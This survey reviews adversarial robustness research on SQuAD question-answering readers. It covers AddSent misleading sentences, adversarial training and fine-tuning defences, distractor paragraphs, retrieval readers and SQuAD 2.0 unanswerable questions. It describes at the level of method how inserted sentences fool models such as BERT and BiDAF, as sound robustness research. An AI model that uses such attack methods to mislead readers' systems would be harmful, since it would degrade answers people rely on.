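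In 100 AddSent examples, the added sentence tended to mislead QANet when it altered a question word that had contributed little to the model's answer. One question asked whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV. "Super" had contributed little, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the answer. Added sentences also misled QANet when the altered word, such as "hotel", was missing from the original paragraph. They failed when they left out a word that had contributed a lot. For example, a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not change the answer to a question about Victoria's economic rank in Australia, because "Australia" had a high contribution. When the researchers put "Australia" back into the sentence, it misled QANet.

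Of 1,000 attacks checked for this pattern, 508 had succeeded. The success rate was 37% when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective with a high contribution, and 60% otherwise. So the contributions help predict which attacks work but leave much unexplained. The repaired attacks are weaker evidence than this count, because several of them also moved the sentence to the front, and restoring the important words brings the sentence closer to a real answer. For example, "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" is a much better reply to a question about the Count of Melfi than the original "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco".

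### Training against the attack

An obvious remedy is to add such sentences to the training data. Correcting one by hand for every training question would have cost too much, so Jia and Liang used the uncorrected sentences that AddSent's rules produced. They trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. On unaltered SQuAD, its F1 fell only slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1.

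AddSentMod, a slightly changed version of the test, puts the misleading sentence at the front of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, with "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained BiDAF scored 39.2 on it, and the ordinary one scored 34.3. Apparently the retraining had mostly taught the model to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of names.

AddSentMod changes two things at once, so its results cannot show which one mattered. Wang and Bansal (2018) separated the two changes in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. Their training procedure, AddSentDiverse, inserts the sentence at a random place and draws the fake answer from all SQuAD training answers of the right type. They used a stronger version of BiDAF with self-attention and pretrained word vectors, and altered examples made up 20% of the training data. The table gives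 F1 scores.

| Training data | Unaltered | Sentence at end | Sentence at front | Random place | Front, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The model trained on AddSent loses 27.6 points when the misleading sentence moves to the front of the passage, and another 5.1 when the fake answers change too. The main cue it had learned was the sentence's position. The ordinary model, trained without these added sentences, does about equally badly wherever the sentence goes.

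Wang and Bansal could predict the bias from where they had put the misleading sentence in training. A model trained with the sentence always first scored 79.8 when the test sentence came first and 60.2 when it came last. A model trained with it always sixth, which is at or near the end of many SQuAD paragraphs, scored 77.7 when the test sentence came last and 64.4 when it came first. With the sentence always third, the scores were much closer, at 75.5 and 72.8.

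They also gave the reader two signals for each word, showing whether a synonym or an antonym of it appears in the other text. These help to spot AddSent's replacements, such as "foreign" for "domestic". The signals helped little with ordinary training, raising F1 under AddSent by 2.2 points to 44.6, but the same reader scored 78.9 after training with AddSentDiverse.

These results suggest that much of the failure comes from SQuAD's paragraphs, since nearly the same network, trained on mostly the same questions, can learn to reject the misleading sentences wherever they appear. Of the errors that remained in the best version, 63.7% were on questions it also got wrong without an added sentence. But the sentences in every test in the table were made the same way as the training sentences, by altering the question and inserting a fake answer. A score of 77 shows that the model can handle sentences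 made this way, but it may still be misled by other kinds.

### Small doses of the attack

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used further training to diagnose why a model fails on altered paragraphs. They trained a SQuAD model further on a few altered examples. If the model recovers on altered paragraphs and keeps its score on the original ones, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it fails to improve, the fault is more likely in the model itself.

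After training on 400 altered examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on original and altered paragraphs, but its score on the original ones dropped by about 7%. QANet behaved similarly. Liu and colleagues again suspected that the models were using a position cue. Ignoring the last sentence helps on altered paragraphs but hurts when the answer is in the last sentence of an original one.

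Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, shuffled the sentences of the altered paragraphs to test whether the gain from fine-tuning depends on where the added sentence appears. They used ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with about 14 million parameters. Fine-tuning on 700 randomly chosen examples raised F1 by 10.3 points with the added sentence at the end and by 4.9 points after shuffling, so about half of the gain seems to depend on position.

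Chen and Tanrikulu got better results, with gains of 12.4 and 7.0 points, by fine-tuning on the 500 examples on which the model's F1 had varied most during training. F1 fell from 86.3 to 83.6 on ordinary SQuAD and from 49.8 to 46.9 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The gains are probably overstated, because the fine-tuning examples came from the same 1,787 examples used for testing, and the paper describes no held-out portion.

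A model can also learn to rely on the number of added sentences. In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write five misleading sentences for each SQuAD question, then trained ELECTRA-small with one to five of them at the end of the paragraph. Without such training, adding one sentence cut the model's F1 from 83.9 to 29.3. After training with one sentence at the end, it scored 84.2 on paragraphs with one sentence at the end, but only 34.4 with two at the end and 24.1 with one at the front.

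Readers trained with four or five sentences did much better. They scored above 75 with up to five sentences at the end, and above 70 with two to five at the front. But they scored below 40 with a single sentence at the front, and Marcus could not explain why. They may have learned to reject sentences at the end and groups of similar sentences, which would not help them reject a lone sentence at the front.

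No one checked by hand whether the generated sentences conflicted with the correct answer, and some look like second answers. One question asked how committees in the Scottish Parliament compare to other systems. The correct answer is "stronger", but the added sentence compared the same committees to elephants in the African savannah. In a sample of 100 errors, 29 came from sentences that kept some of the question's nouns in this way, so the drop to 29.3 partly reflects a faulty test.

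The largest recovery on record, reported by Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, is also the least reliable. They fine-tuned the larger ELECTRA-base on a mixture of ordinary and AddSent examples, and exact match rose from 68.9% to 88.4% under AddSent and from 85.5% to 90.0% on ordinary SQuAD. But the mixture included 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, exactly the size of the development set used for testing. If those are the same questions, both gains may come from memorised answers.

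### Reranking without retraining

Majumder and colleagues reordered a question-answering model's answers without changing the model. Their system, MAARS, takes the model's ten highest-ranked answer spans and finds the sentence that contains each one. It counts the words in names (of people, places, organisations and so on) that each sentence shares with the question, and puts the spans from the sentence with the highest count first. Spans that tie stay in the model's original order.

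On the altered AddSent questions alone, this raised BiDAF's F1 from 21.4 to 45.4 and BERT's from 40.9 to 61.2. More elaborate defences helped less. *QAInfomax* (2019) adds a training objective meant to stop the model from relying on surface cues, and in the same comparison it raised BERT's F1 to only 41.8. *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020), which matches parts of the question to parts of the text, scored 50.5 on altered questions that begin with a question word, compared with 39.2 for BERT.

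MAARS works so well because it counts matching names, and AddSent's sentences often change a name from the question. They did so in 75 of the 100 BiDAF failures that Jia and Liang examined. MAARS helps less against a different attack, which appends fixed strings of near-gibberish found by a search for text that misleads BiDAF. Against that attack, the effect of reranking on F1 ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 5.3. Majumder and colleagues took the success of such a simple rule as a warning about the test, since a more complex defence might also be relying on something this simple.

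The rule also overrides correct answers. In the lighthouse example, the only name in the question is Harnwick, which appears in the sentence that gives the date 1874. The next sentence says that Ada Morrow designed "it". If "1874" is among the reader's ten best spans, MAARS will move it ahead of "Ada Morrow", even without the added sentence about Thomas Vane.

On unaltered SQuAD questions, reranking lowered BERT's F1 from 89.4 to 80.2. BiDAF lost only 0.1 points, perhaps because it relied more on matching words, so the reranker more often chose the same answer. For BERT, the gain on altered questions outweighs the loss on unaltered ones only if more than about 31% of questions come with an AddSent-style sentence.

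## Tests that add whole paragraphs

One extra sentence barely lengthens a SQuAD paragraph. To test readers on contexts the size of an article, Clark and Gardner joined all the SQuAD paragraphs from each Wikipedia article into one document, a setting known as document-level SQuAD. Their reader was a recurrent network that added self-attention to BiDAF. After ordinary SQuAD training, it had an F1 of 80.78 when it received the right paragraph. (Their figures here come from the 2017 preprint, which they revised for a conference in 2018.)

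For each question, a search step ranked the document's paragraphs by the words they shared with the question, giving more weight to words that are rare in the article. In a question about the largest subspecies of the tiger, for example, "subspecies" gets more weight than "tiger", which appears throughout the article. The reader then processed the top paragraphs one at a time, added the start and end scores of each span, and returned the highest-scoring span from any of them. Clark and Gardner varied the number of paragraphs from one to 15.

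Adding paragraphs can help in this test because the top-ranked paragraph sometimes lacks the answer. But each new paragraph also adds spans that the model could mistake for the answer. For the model trained only on paragraphs that contained the answer, this harm soon outweighed the benefit, and F1 began to fall once it used more than two paragraphs.

Since the reader processes each paragraph separately, the added ones can't dilute its attention or push the answer past the input limit. The scores inside the right paragraph are the same as if it were alone. Any new error must come from comparing scores between paragraphs.

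For the question "Who was Warsz?", the model correctly picked "nobleman" from a paragraph about Warsaw, which explains that Warsz was a nobleman of the 12th or 13th century. But it gave a higher score to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie" from another paragraph, which names her as one of the most famous people born in Warsaw. For a question about when the Members Debate is held, it scored "1 March 1979", the date of a Scottish referendum, above the correct "Immediately after Decision Time". Nobody wrote these distractors to fool a model, but offering a person for a "who" question and a date for a "when" question was enough to mislead it.

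### Four training objectives

Clark and Gardner tried four remedies, all of which add answerless paragraphs to the training data. For each SQuAD question, they took the article's four top-ranked paragraphs and sampled two of them in each pass over the data. A model can't learn from an answerless paragraph with a plain softmax, because no candidate span is correct, so each remedy also changes the training objective or the input.

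Shared normalisation processes the paragraphs separately but puts their scores into one softmax. Let *D* be the set of paragraphs sampled for a question, $n_q$ the number of tokens in paragraph *q*, and $s_{q,i}$ the start score of token *i* in that paragraph. The probability that the answer starts at token *a* of paragraph *p* is then

$$\frac{e^{s_{p,a}}}{\sum_{q \in D}\sum_{i=1}^{n_q} e^{s_{q,i}}}$$

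The same applies to the end scores. In the earlier example, paragraph A had the answer and candidates scoring 5 and 2, while paragraph B had no answer and candidates scoring 9 and 8. With one softmax over both, the gradients sum to about −0.99 for A and 0.99 for B, instead of zero for each, so training raises A's scores as a group and lowers B's. Adding a constant to every score for one question still leaves the softmax unchanged, so the objective makes scores comparable within a question but not necessarily between questions.

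Merging joins the sampled paragraphs into one text, with a learned separator token before each, and applies the ordinary softmax to the whole text. This also makes the paragraphs compete for probability, but the encoder processes them together during training. A model trained this way can learn to compare paragraphs inside the encoder, which doesn't help at test time, when it processes each paragraph alone.

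With the no-answer option, the reader computes an extra score, *z*, for the possibility that the paragraph has no answer. Let $s_i$ and $g_j$ be the start and end scores of tokens *i* and *j*, let *a* and *b* be the correct start and end, and let *R* be the sum of $e^{s_i+g_j}$ over every choice of *i* and *j*. The loss is

$$\begin{cases} -\log\dfrac{e^{s_a+g_b}}{e^{z}+R} & \text{if the paragraph contains the answer} \\[2ex] -\log\dfrac{e^{z}}{e^{z}+R} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

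The preprint misprints the sums in the exponents as products, which Clark and Gardner corrected in the 2018 version. If a paragraph's only plausible answer has a combined score of 10 and *z* is 12, the probability of "no answer" is 0.88. Adding 5 to *z* and to every span's combined score leaves that probability unchanged, so one paragraph's scores can still be shifted relative to another's. Subtracting *z* from each span's score would remove this shift, but the preprint describes ranking spans only by the sum of their start and end scores.

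The sigmoid objective drops the softmax and computes each token's start and end probabilities separately, applying $1/(1+e^{-s_i})$ to the token's score $s_i$ for each. A start score of 3 then means a probability of 0.95 regardless of the other tokens' scores, so scores should be comparable across paragraphs.

| Training | F1 on the right paragraph alone | As paragraphs are added |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-bearing paragraphs only | 80.78 | Falls after two |
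| Sigmoid | 79.05 | Some benefit, but falls with many |
| Merging | 80.26 | Some benefit, but falls with many |
| No-answer option | 80.71 | Some benefit, but falls with many |
| Shared normalisation | 80.23 | Does not fall; 72.37 with 15 |

Shared normalisation lowered the score on single paragraphs by about half a point. Its best document-level result came with 15 paragraphs, the most that Clark and Gardner tried, so more paragraphs might have helped. The other three readers were also trained on paragraphs without answers, but they still lost accuracy when they had many paragraphs to choose from. Clark and Gardner think that merging and the no-answer option did worse because neither requires scores from separate runs of the reader to be comparable. That can't explain the sigmoid reader's worse results, because it was already weaker on single paragraphs.

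In *When to Fold'em*, Ho, Zhou and He (2021) reran the released code with small changes to the training settings. The paragraph-trained reader again did very poorly as the number of paragraphs rose, but the reader with shared normalisation held up. On single paragraphs the two were about equal, with F1 scores of 80.5 and 80.7.

### Short paragraphs or ambiguous questions

Clark and Gardner ran the same comparison on TriviaQA, which pairs questions from trivia enthusiasts with documents from the web. In TriviaQA web, each question comes with one document that contains the answer, and even the reader without any remedy improved as it received more paragraphs. In TriviaQA unfiltered, each question comes with several documents, and the system isn't told which contain the answer. The same reader's accuracy eventually fell on this version, but it fell soonest on SQuAD.

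They suggest that SQuAD's short paragraphs are part of the cause, because a model trained on them sees less irrelevant text. Their TriviaQA paragraphs had up to 400 tokens, about three times the length of an average SQuAD paragraph. A model trained on these longer paragraphs has to reject more wrong spans for every right one.

However, the two TriviaQA versions used the same maximum paragraph length and gave different results, so the text used at test time must matter too. The answer's wording can also appear many times in a TriviaQA document, and any copy counts as correct, so an extra paragraph may give the model another chance to be right.

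Some SQuAD questions also make little sense without their original paragraph, because crowdworkers wrote each question with that paragraph in front of them. Clark and Gardner labelled 500 SQuAD questions by hand. They could understand 67.4% without any context and another 22.6% once they knew the article's title. For example, "What individual is the school named after?" is clear if the article is about Harvard University. The remaining 10%, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?", depended on the paragraph. In a long article, a question like this may have several reasonable answers, but only one counts as correct.

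Ambiguity could account for much of the gap that remains after shared normalisation. If the reader with shared normalisation got every paragraph-dependent question wrong and kept its usual accuracy on the rest, its F1 would drop from 80.2 to about 72.2, almost exactly its actual score. The match is partly luck, since the reader must get some ambiguous questions right and some clear ones wrong. But ambiguity can't explain why the reader without shared normalisation did worse, because both readers faced the same questions and paragraphs.

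*Weaver* (Raison, Mazaré and colleagues, 2018) reports figures that allow an estimate of each effect's size. Its model, a recurrent reader also called Weaver, has an F1 of 82.4 on single SQuAD paragraphs. The version trained on single paragraphs scored 69.7 on full Wikipedia articles, which are about 40 times as long. Another version, trained on the right paragraph plus five random ones from the same article with one softmax over all six, scored 75.9. The change in training therefore recovered 6.2 of the 12.7 points lost. Ambiguous questions and whatever else makes articles harder can together explain at most the other 6.5.

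Neither experiment directly tests Clark and Gardner's suggestion about paragraph length. A direct test would train readers on the same SQuAD questions with longer answer-bearing paragraphs, then run the document-level test. The results show that about half of Weaver's drop in performance on articles came from its training, but they don't explain why SQuAD readers fail sooner than TriviaQA readers.

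### Readers that search Wikipedia

In practice, a question-answering system usually has to find its own text. DrQA, built by Chen and colleagues, retrieves five Wikipedia articles for each question and runs a SQuAD-trained recurrent reader over their paragraphs. On SQuAD development questions, the reader's exact-match score was 69.5% given the right paragraph and 49.4% given the full article containing it. The full system, searching all of Wikipedia, scored 27.1%.

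Retrieval accounts for part of that last drop, because the answer's wording appeared somewhere in the five articles for only 77.8% of the questions. If failed searches were the only problem, the system would still score about 54%. Most of the remaining drop comes from choosing among candidates, but the full system's slightly simpler reader may also contribute, as may articles that contain the right words without answering the question.

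Chen and colleagues blamed many of the errors within the right article on "highly topical sentences" and on the ambiguity of SQuAD questions. Their reader model depends heavily on matching words. One set of its inputs marks words identical to a question word, and another marks words with similar meanings. Removing either set alone lowered F1 on single paragraphs by 1.5 points, but removing both lowered it from 78.8 to 59.4. An article about the question's subject will contain many sentences that match the question's wording and could mislead such a model.

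Clark and Gardner also tested their shared-normalisation reader on Chen and colleagues' articles. Its exact match score was 59.1%, about ten points above DrQA's reader but five points below its own result on the documents built from SQuAD paragraphs. The articles include paragraphs that were filtered out of SQuAD. Editors had also changed some of the text since the questions were written, so some questions may no longer have an answer in the articles.

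More retrieved text can help a system like DrQA because it may repeat the answer. In *Adaptive Document Retrieval for Deep Question Answering*, Kratzwald and Feuerriegel (2018) varied the number of articles DrQA read for 694 questions from the TREC question-answering competitions. When DrQA searched a small collection with one article containing the answer to each question, reading only the top article worked best. When it searched all of Wikipedia, reading ten worked best because several of them often contained the answer. The best number depends on whether extra articles add right answers or only wrong ones. Choosing the number separately for each question raised exact match on SQuAD questions only from 29.3% to 29.8%.

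A pretrained reader did better but showed a similar weakness. In *End-to-End Open-Domain Question Answering with BERTserini*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD 1.1 and removed the final softmax to compare raw scores across passages. Their system ranks answers by a weighted average of the reader's score and the search engine's score for the passage. They retrieved whole articles, paragraphs or single sentences, and chose how many of each to retrieve so that the first three rows of the table involve about the same amount of text. The last column divides exact match by the share of questions for which the retrieved text contained the answer.

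| Retrieved text | Answer present | Exact match | Exact match as a share of answers present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 articles | 63.1% | 19.1% | 30% |
| 29 paragraphs | 75.0% | 36.6% | 49% |
| 78 sentences | 67.5% | 34.0% | 50% |
| 100 paragraphs | 85.8% | 38.6% | 45% |

Yang and colleagues think retrieving whole articles gave the worst results because articles contain many irrelevant sentences that distract the reader. Lower retrieval accuracy explains only some of the difference. But the reader processed each article one paragraph at a time, so its input was never longer. When the system retrieves paragraphs, the search engine has already discarded the irrelevant ones and scored each of the rest. When it retrieves articles, the reader has to choose between an article's paragraphs with much less help from the search engine.

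Going from 29 to 100 paragraphs made the answer available for another 10.8% of questions, but exact match rose by only 2 points. In many failures, the reader model found the right span in one paragraph but scored a wrong span from another paragraph higher. Yang and colleagues considered this the biggest opportunity for improvement.

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-passage BERT*, tested whether sharing a softmax across passages would fix this failure. They trained two BERT readers on the same retrieved passages, many of which did not contain the answer. One reader used a separate softmax for each passage and learned to select a marker at the start of the input when the passage had no answer. The other used one softmax over all the passages for a question. The two readers are equivalent when given a single passage, and their F1 was the same in that case. As the number of passages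 grew, F1 fell substantially with separate softmaxes, while with the shared softmax it rose and then levelled off after about ten passages.

The first reader lost accuracy even though it had been trained on text without answers and could abstain. That training was not enough while each passage had its own softmax. Multiplying each answer's score by a separate model's estimate of the passage's relevance reduced the drop in accuracy but didn't eliminate it.

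With those relevance scores included, the shared softmax raised F1 on SQuAD questions from 52.5 to 59.0, compared with gains of 0.6 to 2.2 points on three other datasets, including TriviaQA. Comparing passages was therefore again least reliable on SQuAD, even though both readers had trained on irrelevant passages. Too little training on such text is thus unlikely to be the whole reason that SQuAD readers do so badly, though the datasets also differ in how their passages were collected.

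### Reading a long text in one pass

A reader that takes in a whole article at once needs no shared normalisation, since one softmax covers every candidate, but the added length might harm the encoder. Raison and colleagues tested this with an improved DrQA reader small enough to process a full article in one pass. After training on single paragraphs, it reached an exact match of 59.1% on full articles, compared with 49.4% for the original DrQA, which read the paragraphs separately. The improved version also had better word vectors, so the gain isn't all due to reading the article in one pass, but the model could still handle inputs 40 times longer than those in training. Training on full articles raised exact match further, to 64.7%.

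Newer encoders make one-pass reading practical for pretrained models too. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, 16 times BERT's limit, and NeoBERT accepts 4,096. In *Avey-B*, Acharya and Hammoud (2026) tested both on an artificial extraction task. They filled a text with random tokens and hid one or two values in it, each next to a key. Given a key, the model had to extract the value. In 60% of the examples, two values had the same key, and the question specified whether to return the first or the second.

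Random filler did little harm at the lengths tested. The smaller ModernBERT's score rose from 67.7% with 1,000 tokens to 70.7% with 8,000 when the values mixed letters and digits, and from 67.0% to 70.5% when they were purely numeric. NeoBERT's score fell from 79.7% with 1,000 tokens to 74.7% with 4,000 on the mixed values, but did not fall on the numeric ones.

But the test may be too easy, because the filler contains nothing that resembles an answer except, in some examples, the second value. It may also be too hard, because those examples seem to require counting. A model that always found the values but guessed when there were two would score 70%, close to ModernBERT's result at every length. ModernBERT's steady score may mean only that it could find a key in irrelevant text but could not count.

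*ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) tested the effect of longer inputs on ordinary benchmarks. Continued pretraining on long documents raised a ModernBERT model's input limit to 8,192 tokens, but its F1 on question answering rose by only 0.34 points. Neither of these studies added real paragraphs to the context of a SQuAD-trained reader, so they don't show whether irrelevant paragraphs would lead ModernBERT to a wrong answer.

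### Combining many passages

Izacard and Grave (2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. It encodes the question with each passage separately, then a decoder attends to all the encoded passages together. Unlike the readers above, it writes an answer instead of marking a span. It trains on many passages at once, and they found that its accuracy improved as it received more of them. The order of the passages doesn't affect its answer because the encoder doesn't use their positions, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) explains.

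In *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Oh and Thorne (2023) gave this model a passage known to contain the answer and added up to four others, using 2,539 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. The added passages were either random or chosen by a standard search method for their word overlap with the question, leaving out any that contained the answer. The table shows how many of the model's originally correct answers changed. The last row is calculated by assuming that each similar passage carries the same independent risk as the first.

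| Passages added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Similar to the question | 8.3% | 12.5% | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Similar, if risks were independent | 8.3% | 15.9% | 22.9% | 29.3% |

One passage similar to the question did four times as much harm as four random ones, though it added about a quarter as much text. As more similar passages were added, the harm levelled off much faster than it would if each passage carried an independent risk of causing an error. This could happen if some questions were much easier to disrupt than others. The later passages may also have been less similar to the question than the first.

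Oh and Thorne then gave the model passages from real search systems, adding them one at a time up to 100. With the best of three systems, its exact match on Natural Questions was 52.5% with all 100 passages, but it gave the right answer to 62.3% of the questions at some point as passages were added. The gap of almost ten points overstates how much a system could gain by leaving out later passages. To stop at the right moment, the system would need the correct answer in advance, and a model that switches between two answers as passages are added has many chances to give the right one.

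Some of the measured harm also came from the scoring. Oh and Thorne examined 100 cases in which an added passage had turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. In 51, the new answer was also acceptable, for example because it was spelled differently or several actors had played the same character. They tried to correct for this by having two language models judge the answers, and a gap of about nine points remained. But GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted 77.6% of the final answers, while Claude 2 accepted 60.9% of the same answers. A lenient judge also has more chances to accept a wrong answer when it scores up to 100 attempts.

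When a passage changed a correct answer, the new answer appeared in that passage 67.7% of the time. In the other cases, the passage seems to have disrupted the model's choice without supplying the new answer. Harmful passages were hard to detect in advance. Oh and Thorne trained three classifiers to tell them from helpful ones, and the one based on RoBERTa labelled essentially every passage helpful. Keeping only the passages the model attended to most lowered its accuracy, because harmful passages often received a lot of attention too.

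## Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

A model trained only on SQuAD 1.1 never has to recognize that a paragraph doesn't contain the answer. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD 2.0, which combines questions from the old version with 53,775 new ones about the same paragraphs. The new questions sound reasonable, but the paragraph doesn't answer them, so the correct response is to abstain.

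### Writing questions without answers

For each paragraph of an article, crowdworkers wrote up to five questions that could not be answered from that paragraph. Each question had to refer to people, places or things in the paragraph, and the worker had to highlight a phrase there that seemed a plausible answer. The instructions suggested altering an existing SQuAD question. In their example, the paragraph gives the United Nations Development Programme's explanation of decentralization, but the altered question is about the local government's explanation.

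One paragraph, from the article on the Endangered Species Act, mentions a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", which the paragraph doesn't give. The worker highlighted "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as a plausible answer, since it is the name of a law and appears shortly after "1937 treaty". A model that relies on type matching and lexical overlap would probably choose it.

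Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of the new questions by the reason they have no answer:

| Reason | Share | Content of the paragraph | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 9% | Some hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" |
| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforest spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" |
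| Swapped name, number or date | 21% | A sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report | "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for customers with two or more premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought a battle and went back | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" |
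| Other missing information | 24% | Researchers concluded in 2011 that *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" |
| None: the paragraph does answer it | 7% | | |

Antonyms and swapped names, numbers or dates account for 41% of the sample. AddSent makes the same kinds of change, but in a sentence added to the paragraph.

### Deciding when to abstain

Models for SQuAD 2.0 give "no answer" its own score, as in Clark and Gardner's no-answer option. According to Tran and Kretchmar, BERT-style models usually represent "no answer" with the marker at the start of the input, which they score like a one-token span. The simplest policy is to return the highest-scoring option. Rajpurkar and colleagues instead had the model abstain whenever the probability of "no answer" exceeded a threshold.

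Suppose someone asks who repaired the lighthouse at Harnwick, which the passage doesn't mention. If "Ada Morrow" has a combined score of 9, "no answer" has 7, and nothing else comes close, the probability of "no answer" is 0.12. The reader returns "Ada Morrow" if the threshold is 0.5 and correctly abstains if it is 0.1. But at the lower threshold, it also withholds right answers whenever the probability of "no answer" is above 0.1.

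Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the development set. This worked slightly better than returning the most probable option, possibly because a third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with about half of the questions in the development and test sets.

On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full marks and any other response earns none. A reader that always abstains therefore gets an F1 of 48.9 on the test set, the percentage of questions that are unanswerable. The best system in the 2018 paper, Clark and Gardner's no-answer reader with ELMo pretrained word vectors, scored 66.3, which was 23.2 points below the human score of 89.5. On SQuAD 1.1, a reader of the same design had scored 85.8, 5.4 points below humans. The gap was far wider on SQuAD 2.0, even though the human score on SQuAD 1.1 is probably too low because it comes from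 one person's answers, while the SQuAD 2.0 score uses a majority vote.

When this reader answered unanswerable questions in the development set, 55% of its answers exactly matched the phrase the crowdworker had highlighted, compared with 46% for people who made the same mistake. The highlighted phrases were effective distractors for both, although people scored much higher overall.

### Easier ways to make unanswerable questions

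Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried two automatic methods of making unanswerable questions. One, following Clark and Gardner, pairs a question with another paragraph from the same article that shares words with the question. The other alters the question using Jia and Liang's rules. They trained and tested the ELMo reader on each kind separately, using the same answerable test questions each time.

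| Source of the unanswerable questions | F1 |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SQuAD 2.0) | 67.6 |
| Pairing with another paragraph | 83.0 |
| Altering the question by rule | 89.6 |

The paired paragraphs were often not very relevant to the question, and nothing ensured that they contained a plausible answer. However, models encounter this kind of text in document-level SQuAD. The score of 83.0 suggests that rejecting one such paragraph is fairly easy after suitable training, but Clark and Gardner's no-answer model still lost accuracy when it had many paragraphs to choose from.

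### Where scores stand now

Models soon improved on SQuAD 2.0. On Stanford's public leaderboard, an ensemble of BERT-based models surpassed human performance on both EM and F1 in March 2019. The leading entry in May 2024, an ensemble from June 2021, had an F1 of 93.2.

General-purpose language models can also do the task without being trained on SQuAD. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 examples. Leading models, including versions of Gemini and Claude, wrongly answered between 8.5% and 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without further training answered between 29% and 51%. Fine-tuning three of the open-weight models raised their exact-match scores by 21 to 34 points. The fine-tuned models also answered fewer unanswerable questions and abstained less often on answerable ones.

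The error rate of the leading models may be close to the lowest the dataset can measure. If 7% of the supposedly unanswerable questions have answers, as in the 2018 sample, a reader that never made a mistake would still be marked wrong on about 7% of them. But success on SQuAD 2.0 doesn't mean the problem is solved elsewhere. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that language models trained to reason still fail on unanswerable questions.

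SQuAD 2.0 adds unanswerable questions but keeps the passages short. A high score is evidence that a model checks whether the text supports an answer, but not that it can handle a longer text or pick the right paragraph out of several.

### Testing the same readers with a misleading sentence

If models trained on SQuAD 1.1 fail because they never learned to check an answer, training them on SQuAD 2.0 instead should make them harder to mislead. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*. They took the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa (similar to BERT but with longer pretraining on more text) and SpanBERT (pretrained to fill in runs of masked words), and fine-tuned one copy of each on SQuAD 1.1 and another on SQuAD 2.0. They then added a misleading sentence to the paragraphs of answerable questions.

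They made the sentences with a version of AddOneSent. For example, the correct answer to a question about the body of water to the east is the Colorado River, and the added sentence is "Sea is the name of the water body that is found to the west." Unlike Jia and Liang, they had no crowdworkers to correct the sentences, and 31 of the 100 sentences they examined made no sense. The table gives F1 scores on answerable questions.

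| Reader | Training data | May it abstain? | Original | With added sentence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SQuAD 1.1 | No | 88.4 | 63.8 | 24.6 |
| BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | Yes | 78.4 | 55.2 | 23.2 |
| BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | No | 88.5 | 69.6 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 1.1 | No | 91.5 | 70.5 | 21.0 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 2.0 | Yes | 84.8 | 58.0 | 26.8 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 2.0 | No | 91.4 | 75.1 | 16.4 |
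| SpanBERT | SQuAD 1.1 | No | 91.5 | 68.6 | 22.9 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | Yes | 85.8 | 58.9 | 26.8 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | No | 91.3 | 75.8 | 15.5 |

When the readers could abstain, training on SQuAD 2.0 seemed to give no clear benefit. The loss got slightly smaller for BERT and larger for RoBERTa and SpanBERT. But many of the errors were now abstentions rather than wrong answers. With SQuAD 1.1 training, the added sentence turned RoBERTa's right answer into a wrong one on 24.5% of questions. With SQuAD 2.0 training, this happened on only 8.0%, but RoBERTa switched from a right answer to an abstention on another 20.5%. BERT and SpanBERT also gave far fewer wrong answers and abstained instead.

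F1 penalizes these two errors equally, since an abstention on an answerable question scores zero. Despite their lower scores, the readers trained on SQuAD 2.0 would be the better choice in a system where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

Tran and colleagues then removed the option to abstain, so each reader had to return its best span. On the original paragraphs, readers trained on SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 now scored almost the same. Adding the misleading sentence lowered both groups' scores, but the drop was 22% to 32% smaller for the readers trained on SQuAD 2.0.

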